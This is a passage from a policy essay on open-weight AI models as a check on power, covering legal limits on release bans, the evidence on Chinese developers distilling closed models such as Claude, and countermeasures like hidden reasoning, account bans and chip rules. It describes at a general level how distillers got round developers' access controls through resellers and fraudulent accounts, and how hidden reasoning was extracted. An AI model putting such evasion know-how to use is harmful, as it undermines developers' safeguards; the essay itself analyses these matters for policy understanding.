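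If a court followed the DVD case, the government would need an important reason for the order and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. An order against one model would have a fair chance of being upheld if tests showed that the model could shut down hospitals. An indefinite ban on every open model above a certain size would be harder to defend, particularly if companies had no quick way to appeal.

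A government can delay a release while the case is in court, even if its case is weak. In 2016 an appeals court let the State Department keep a group from posting designs for 3D-printed guns while the group's lawsuit continued, partly because nobody could take the files back once they were online. Model weights can't be taken back either. This makes them useful as a check on power, but it also gives a judge a reason to leave an order in place until the case is over, and by then the model may be years old.

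The company also has to be willing to sue. Meta wants the government's support and sells its best models itself, so it might give up an open release to avoid a fight. In the election example, the president could call the order a national security measure. The newspapers waiting for the model would then depend on Meta's lawyers and on judges the president was trying to sideline.

The US government's case would also depend on what other countries publish. As long as China's Moonshot offers a better model to anyone in the world, an order against a weaker American model prevents little harm, and a judge may ask why it is necessary. If the Chinese government stopped releases there, that objection would be much weaker, and the American order could be easier to defend in court.

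The American and Chinese governments could also act together. They set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, and the Lawfare article that predicts a Chinese clampdown urges Washington to encourage and shape that clampdown. If the two governments agreed to stop companies from releasing models above some level of hacking ability, all but Mistral of the nine companies best placed to lead in open models would have to comply.

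## How much open models owe to distillation from closed ones

A company may have its government's permission to publish a model and still be unable to build a good enough one. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government say the strongest Chinese open models learned many of their abilities from closed American models. If they are right, open models partly depend on the companies they are supposed to check, and those companies could weaken future open models by cutting off their developers' access to closed ones.

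The size of this danger depends on how much worse open models would be if their developers had never distilled closed ones. Many people have accused these developers of distillation, but hardly anyone has measured how much it improved their models.

### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software. It collects prompts, each with a faulty program and a request to fix it, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It filters the teacher's answers, for instance by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail, and then trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a dataset usually has around a million prompts, and that the prompts are often the hardest part to get.

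Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the teacher answered a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student, whose weights are θ, gives each of these tokens some probability p. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

summed over every token of every answer. Each term is a penalty for one token. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave that token 1%, the penalty is 4.6. The student does best by expecting whatever the teacher would write next, whether or not it is correct. This is why developers filter the answers. It is also why, according to Lambert, Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude.

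In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. These carry much more information than the one token the teacher wrote. But Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed developers' services don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

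A student model can train on just the teacher's final answers, which any customer can collect. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers, is more valuable because it contains a method the student can learn to use elsewhere, whereas the answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number. Closed developers usually hide these traces for this reason.

A company can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several repairs for the same program, the teacher scores them, and the company trains the student to write more like the highest-scoring ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A grader is most useful where no simple test exists. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, gives the example of translating a large program into another programming language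 while keeping all its features.

Finally, the teacher can write the training tasks. It might produce thousands of faulty programs, each with a test, for the student to practise on. The closed model still contributes to what the student learns, even though the student never sees its solutions.

The word "distillation" in a company's technical report often refers to something else. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers now commonly train separate versions of their own model to specialise in mathematics, programming and other fields, and then combine these skills in one student. DeepSeek did this for V4. The student writes its own answers, and training reduces the average of

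Σ log [p_student(y_t) / p_teacher(y_t)]

over those answers, which penalises it for writing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Alibaba found that a Qwen3 student scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition when it learned in this way and 55.0% when it only imitated the teacher's text. Researchers at Microsoft have developed a version that needs only the teacher's text, but the standard method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Developers have that access to their own models and to open ones, but not to Claude.

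### What Anthropic found

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The token figures below are rough because they assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is Lambert's guess.

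| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | – |

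Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce a substitute for Claude's hidden reasoning traces.

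If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is good evidence that the companies used Claude heavily and that some of this use was for training. It doesn't show how much this improved their models. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for the export controls it supports. But its count could understate distillation, since it includes only the campaigns Anthropic detected on its own model.

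Lambert thinks the amounts of distilled data for Moonshot and MiniMax were large enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's amount was too small to matter for V4. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used a 20-billion-token dataset at the stage where such data would be most useful.

CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used at this stage for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. It argues that the extracted tokens, even when divided among three companies, would exceed that dataset by orders of magnitude. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and on Lambert's assumption it got fewer tokens than the R1 dataset contained.

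### Does heavy use prove dependence?

The US government made a much stronger claim in September. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, but not by how much.

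The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This is puzzling because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first release, which may explain some of the later teachers, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not withdraw. The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but outsiders have to judge the claim without it.

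CNAS makes a similar inference from the companies' behaviour, arguing that such an investment would be a remarkable mistake if it were not paying off. It probably is paying off, but answers from closed models are so cheap that even a small benefit would make them worth buying. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable as $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, the 34 to 85 billion tokens attributed to Moonshot would cost between $1.7 million and $4.3 million. Paying for input and evading Anthropic's controls would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company that raised $2 billion in May 2026.

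Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research openly aimed at imitating the reasoning of Western models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, saying Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS adds that China has a less developed industry for buying training data from human experts, which suggests that companies get such data from American models instead.

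Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, draws a different conclusion from the same fact in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (June 2026). Western developers pay experts in law, medicine and mathematics to write down their reasoning, which he regards as distilling from humans. China has plenty of such experts too. He thinks Chinese companies use models instead because models are much cheaper and easier to deal with, and that a domestic industry of experts writing down their reasoning could grow quickly if the companies needed one. If he is right, losing closed models to distill from would raise their costs and slow them for a while, but not stop them.

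### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most important accusation for open models' role as a check on power concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best open-weight model when it came out. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it. He said Moonshot used an internal platform to switch between ways of accessing American models and avoid detection. Johnson noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

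Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in fifteen days (as reported by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). His timeline omits Fable's first launch, which came 37 days before K3 by scaling01's count. Fable was then unavailable for a time because of American export controls, but Moonshot could have collected some of its answers in June.

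Even 37 days is very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but it might be enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training. The agencies could therefore be right that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable's output for K3, even if K3 would have been almost as good without it. Lambert thinks that training on Fable's output probably had no effect on either K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. Older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been using since 2025, could still have contributed more.

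OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Because the campaign began so shortly before K3's launch, it seems more likely to have helped K3's successors than K3 itself.

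Independent researchers have since reported that outsiders could recover such hidden reasoning. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, their work suggests that Moonshot may have done so and also implicates GLM-5.2. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so the model in the best-known example of an open model protecting someone may have learned partly from closed ones.

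China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, saying they lacked evidence and legal backing (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the short time between the American and Chinese releases and said some Chinese models already had world-leading abilities. It also said many American companies distil from Chinese models. The ministry responded to the three agencies' September advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

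The ministry's point about timing is a good reply to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't apply to older teacher models. Its point about world-leading abilities is weaker than it looks, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to distillation from versions of Opus.

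Some of the argument is about ownership and has little to do with how much distillation helps. Several AI experts told Washington that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, as Shen reported. A Chinese intellectual property specialist said that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a lawsuit, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Even if both are right, Kimi K3 could still owe a great deal to Claude. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that it owes that much. She told DW, in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

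### What experiments have measured

*The Distillation Game* (2026) includes a small controlled experiment with closed teachers. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open Meta model with about three billion weights. One copy learned only from questions and their correct answers, while others learned from the reasoning of a Gemini, Claude or GPT model. The researchers tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

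| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning traces raised scores enormously on the easier test but only slightly on the harder one, where Gemini's added less than a percentage point. The untrained model's scores are so low that part of the improvement may come from learning to set out an answer properly. The experiment compares traces with bare answers, rather than a closed model's traces with an open model's, so it doesn't measure what a developer would lose if it had to switch from one to the other.

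DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into larger students by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the results to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. On the MATH benchmark, the students matched models that had used more than a hundred times as much computing power in pretraining, the first broad stage of training. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, the saving was only several-fold.

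| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that judged distillation by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability had passed to the student. R1 is also open, so anyone can still use it as a teacher if closed developers cut off access.

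Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold. Its estimate rests on a few cases that measure different things, such as the amount of data used or the size of the model. A several-fold reduction would help Chinese developers considerably. In 2025, however, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for a gap that large.

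*Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, found that distillation is particularly worthwhile when a teacher model already exists, which helps to explain why the saving can be so large. A Chinese company that queries Claude is in this position, because Anthropic has already paid to train Claude.

### Why the contribution may be shrinking

Beren argues that most of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training in which closed models play little part. In this stage, a model tries to solve a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and Beren says that adding another model's answers does harm because they are not what the model being trained would have written.

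Reinforcement learning can't start if the student model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. Beren accepts that a few distilled answers are very useful for getting it started. But he points out that DeepSeek trained a version of R1 using reinforcement learning alone. This was less efficient and produced a somewhat odd model, but it worked. A developer can also have the student attempt each problem many times, keep the correct answers and train on those.

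Lambert likewise thinks that distillation adds less to the final model than it used to, because developers now do far more reinforcement learning after the student has imitated a teacher. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The first set of answers from those models then starts a long process of generating more data, filtering it and training further. He also doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest closed models as graders during reinforcement learning, because this would cost too much and wouldn't help much.

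His most surprising observation is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, found it very hard to improve their student models by switching to the strongest teachers available. A smaller, less obvious model often worked better. A leading actor that withheld only its newest model might therefore do little harm to open developers. They might even manage with open teachers, which nobody can take away. According to Fortune, the American company Thinking Machines used the open Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

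However, the open models used as teachers may themselves have been distilled from closed ones. As CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability from an American model, others can distil it from that developer's model. Cutting off access to Claude would not remove abilities that Kimi already has, but it could delay new ones.

Reinforcement learning may not be as independent of closed models as Beren suggests. He says its real difficulties include building varied tasks and checking answers reliably, and a closed model can help with both. Anthropic reports that distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model could learn entirely from its own attempts and still depend on Claude for the problems.

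Hacking ability provides a partial test of how much open models owe to distillation. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic had at first opened Mythos only to selected organisations, so Z.ai would have struggled to distil it on a large scale. Z.ai may have learned related skills from weaker closed models, and the agencies say that it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Still, if Anthropic is right, an open model can approach a closed one in the skill that an election authority most needs, with little chance to learn from it directly.

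### What share belongs to closed teachers?

Distillation from closed models probably helped in the post-training of several leading open ones, particularly in coding and tool use, which Anthropic mentions most often in its accusations. The evidence isn't enough to put a percentage on how much it helped. No public evidence shows that distillation accounts for most of the progress in open models, although the agencies' word "core" suggests that it does. It may well account for most of a particular company's progress in a particular skill.

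A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much losing closed teachers could delay open developers. Suppose every developer's effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. Suppose also that an open developer without closed teachers would need three times as much of it to build the same model. The loss would then delay that developer by log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 years, or nearly six months. Added to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI reports, this would put open models almost ten months behind closed ones.

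But perhaps closed teachers save computing power only in post-training, which takes, say, 30% of the developer's budget. Without closed teachers, the same model would then need 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times as much computing power. That would delay it by about two and a half months and increase the lag to about six and a half. The lag would grow by less if open teachers or human experts could replace most of what closed teachers provide.

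CNAS describes how a developer could measure the gain directly, by training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. Outsiders can't do this for Kimi K3 because they lack Moonshot's training data and the answers it collected, and a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot may already know roughly what the result would be, since developers routinely compare mixtures of training data, but it has little reason to publish.

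A cheaper version could start from the published weights of a model without post-training. Researchers would give four copies the same budget, including the cost of obtaining data. One copy would learn from closed teachers, another from open teachers, a third from human experts and a fourth only from its own successful attempts. Researchers would also have to control who wrote the reinforcement-learning tasks and graded the answers for each copy. They would then test all four on problems no developer had seen, including finding and repairing flaws in the kind of software an election authority uses.

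The starting model should be one trained mainly on older text, because it may otherwise have already learned from closed models' writing on the internet. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because a gain in a model with three billion weights may disappear in one with 2.8 trillion. If the copy taught by open models performed nearly as well as the one taught by closed models at every size, open developers could lose access to Claude and GPT without falling much further behind. If the difference grew with size, losing that access would set back the strongest open models the most.

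## Restricting distillation and computing power to slow open models

Closed American developers can stop other companies from training on their models' outputs, and the US government can stop those companies from renting American chips. Moonshot and Z.ai could still release weights as freely as before, but their new models would come out later or be weaker.

These measures could also cause several releasers to stop at once, because they affect every Chinese developer at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the American government and American AI companies were clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

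### How closed developers keep their outputs from rivals

The simplest measure is to refuse service, as Anthropic does to customers in China. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened its identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had most often posed as these customers. It also shares warning signs with other developers and cloud firms. In July Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said it was closing millions of accounts a week (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), which suggests that distillers quickly replace the accounts they lose.

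Closed developers also hide their models' reasoning traces, which are especially valuable for training. On 12 October Anthropic announced new safeguards for Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that harvested data has fallen by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company giving the equivalent range, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls this early evidence. It can count only the distillation it detects, so the amount it measures would also fall if distillers had found a route it doesn't know about.

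Even a cut this large might leave a distiller with enough data. If Lambert's assumption about the length of each exchange is right, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would have left it with 13 to 33 billion, close to the 20-billion-token dataset used for the open model Olmo 3. A 99% cut would have left at most 3.3 billion, about half of what DeepSeek reportedly used at this stage for R1. The safeguards could therefore be a minor or a serious obstacle, depending on which end of Anthropic's range is right.

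A closed developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter" their responses to such customers. Anthropic had already tried this with Fable 5 and apologised in June, after researchers objected that secretly degraded answers could corrupt honest evaluations. Someone testing whether a model is dangerous may send thousands of similar, difficult prompts, much as a distiller does. If the developer secretly weakens the answers, the model will look safer than it is, and outsiders will know less about what a leading developer's models can do. Anthropic now openly passes suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

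Finally, a developer can keep its best model off the market. In mid-2026 Anthropic sold Opus 4.8 while its stronger Mythos-class models were not yet widely available, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Opus 4.8 led one ranking for about a week before Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook it. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, but the developer loses sales while it waits. Withholding the model also means that only a few people can use the strongest AI, which is what advocates of open models worry about most.

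Withholding one model may not keep rivals from matching its best-known skill. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came to rival Mythos at hacking even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. Anthropic said in its October post that Z.ai had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, which would partly explain how GLM-5.3 caught up. If Z.ai distilled them from models sold to the public, Anthropic would have had to withhold those too to prevent this.

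### Why some outputs will still get through

Resellers, the best-known way around access restrictions, buy access to closed models and sell it to customers whom the developer would turn away. According to Anthropic, one reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Better checks can make resold access scarcer and more expensive, but a developer that blocks accounts too readily will also lose honest customers.

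Conversation records are harder to control. Many people and companies use closed models legitimately and keep the answers, and some of these records may later be sold. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but purchases of third-party conversations remain hard to catch. The closed developer sees only an ordinary customer's conversation. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

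Bought conversations are probably a poor substitute for a planned distillation campaign, because they cover whatever customers happened to ask and would usually lack the model's hidden reasoning. A developer that wanted its model to repair election software might find few useful examples among millions of requests to write emails and plan holidays.

### What Congress has proposed

American law doesn't explicitly prohibit distillation, and existing laws are hard to use against it, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Prosecutors can charge people with computer fraud but struggle to reach them abroad. A company that sues over trade secrets has to link the outputs a rival took to the abilities of the rival's model, and almost nobody outside the rival has the data to do that.

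The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its stated purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would order an assessment of such attacks and create a public list of the attackers. The government could then put them on the Entity List or impose blocking sanctions.

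Sellers need a licence to supply certain American goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Blocking sanctions go further by freezing an organisation's property in the United States and generally forbidding Americans to deal with the organisation. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that under the bill, the Secretary of State would identify the companies involved and a government committee would vote on whether to list them. She concedes that a listed company could still open new accounts.

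Z.ai's history suggests that adding a company to the Entity List would not achieve much on its own. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but the company still released GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June 2026, and the three agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Blocking sanctions would probably do more harm, particularly to a company like Moonshot that wants foreign investors and customers.

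The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. It is unclear whether the full House has voted on it. 虎嗅网 reported in July that it had passed, but The Lobby lists the vote as pending. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

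A milder bill followed in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. That definition could matter more than the guidance, because later laws might copy it. Too broad a definition could discourage developers from distilling open models, which they will need more if they lose access to closed ones.

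| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | In use |
| Hidden reasoning and Anthropic's October safeguards | In use |
| Keeping the best models off public sale | Decided model by model |
| Advice to alter answers for suspected distillers | Published in September, not binding |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee, apparently not law |
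| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, apparently not imposed |
| Licences for remote use of advanced chips | In force since 19 November |

The US government may not need a new law to impose sanctions. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it already has the legal tools to punish industrial-scale fraud. He notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft".

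### The rule on remote access to chips

For years the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and train its model over the internet. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has finished considering public comments. Since 19 November, the rule has required licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad.

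Moonshot is particularly exposed to restrictions on computing power. The US government accuses it of buying systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and renting time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and favours overseas providers.

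The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Faisal writes that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. Moonshot currently releases the best open-weight models, so this would delay the release that matters most to open models' role as a check on power.

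Both kinds of restriction may already be slowing Z.ai. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. One source told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If this is right, the delay has hurt its users less than it might appear. GLM-5.4 is also below the size limit in China's draft export catalogue, which GLM-5.5 would exceed.

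The chip rule could also encourage openness, because a company short of computing power, as Moonshot was when it released Kimi K3, loses less by publishing its weights. Chinese models might then be weaker but more likely to be open.

Developers outside China don't lose any chips under the rule, and they might find some cheaper. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19. The rule may have had little to do with that fall. Still, Mistral and the American releasers can keep working while their Chinese rivals look for computing power.

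Amazon's Ergo trailed closed models by about six months in early December. If Amazon kept up that pace and kept publishing its weights, the best open-weight model would stay about six months behind even if every Chinese developer fell further behind. The Chinese slowdown might still affect some American releasers indirectly. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for its own model and would have to find other models for this if Chinese models stopped improving.

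### A delay or a slower pace?

A restriction can cost open developers some time once, or it can make them progress more slowly for as long as it lasts. The two have very different consequences for the check. If open models start L months behind, lose D months once and then progress a fraction s more slowly than closed models, their lag after t years is

lag = L + D + 12 × s × t.

Suppose L is four months. In one case, open developers lose three months and then continue at their old pace. In the other, they lose nothing at first but advance 25% more slowly, making only nine months' worth of progress each year.

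| Time since the restriction | Lag after a one-off loss of 3 months | Lag at a 25% slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 7 months | 13 months |

After one year the lag is the same in both cases, so even a perfect measurement then would not show which kind of restriction was in place. By the third year the difference is large. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the best open model can, and a leader thirteen months ahead can handle tasks about 9.5 times as long.

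The evidence suggests, though not strongly, that restricting distillation would delay open models rather than make them fall steadily further behind. Open developers keep the abilities they have already learned from closed models, and they can use open teachers, human experts and reinforcement learning to acquire more. If the restriction means that every new model needs, say, twice as much computing power, they will reach each level later, but the gap will stop growing as long as their computing power keeps increasing at the same rate as before. Fedasiuk also expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents homegrown.

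Anthropic believes the effect is larger. Chhabra put the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, but he gave no calculation. Even if he is right, the figure doesn't settle the question of pace, because Chinese developers could have gained those months all at once or gradually since 2024. It also compares the present with a world in which they had never distilled closed models, while the October safeguards can only prevent future distillation.

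Distillation could still affect the pace of open models if closed developers keep opening up new fields, where Lambert expects it to help most. If they do so every year, open developers who can't distill from closed models would lose a little time each year, and the losses would add up.

With chip restrictions, a slower pace is more likely. Each generation of models needs more computing power, so a company that can't expand will fall further behind rivals that can. Moonshot's expectation of a longer interval between releases supports this, because a longer interval would delay every later model as well as the next one.

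But the doubled interval could mean two things. If each release brings the usual improvement but takes twice as long, Moonshot's pace halves and its lag grows by six months a year. If each yearly release instead contains a full year of progress, the lag on release day stays the same and users wait longer for the next model. Suppose, in the second case, that Moonshot is four months behind on release day and closed models improve steadily. Just before the next release, its newest model would be ten months behind on the old schedule and sixteen on the new one. On average, the lag would be three months longer. The difference would matter to an election authority attacked shortly before a new release.

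All this evidence is still weak. The rule has been in force for about two weeks, the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot described what it would expect if it lost all overseas access. Washington may grant some licences, and Chinese chipmakers may supply part of what is missing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. A four-month gap could grow to nine through a single loss of five months or through 20 months at the slower pace in the example.

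### Who gains from a longer lead?

Anthropic gives safety reasons for restricting distillation. It says distilled models approach frontier models in ability but lack comparable safeguards, and could help people cause serious harm through biology or hacking. It also warns that foreign developers could pass the abilities they copy to armies, intelligence services and surveillance systems, and that publishing the weights would spread those abilities beyond any government's control.

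These dangers are serious, but they don't depend much on how a model learned its abilities. People can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, even one whose developer never used Claude. Restricting distillation reduces the danger mainly by making open models less capable, which also weakens them as a check on power. The same ability might help a criminal hack a hospital or help an election authority keep a president's hackers out.

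Supporters of the restrictions also want to protect investment. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to maintain their lead, which he puts at six to twelve months. He fears that Chinese companies will stay that far behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake the Americans when the American market falters. He is right that companies have less reason to pay for research if competitors can cheaply copy the results. But ownership is an awkward argument for the American companies because, as Johnson points out, they face lawsuits from news organisations and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment.

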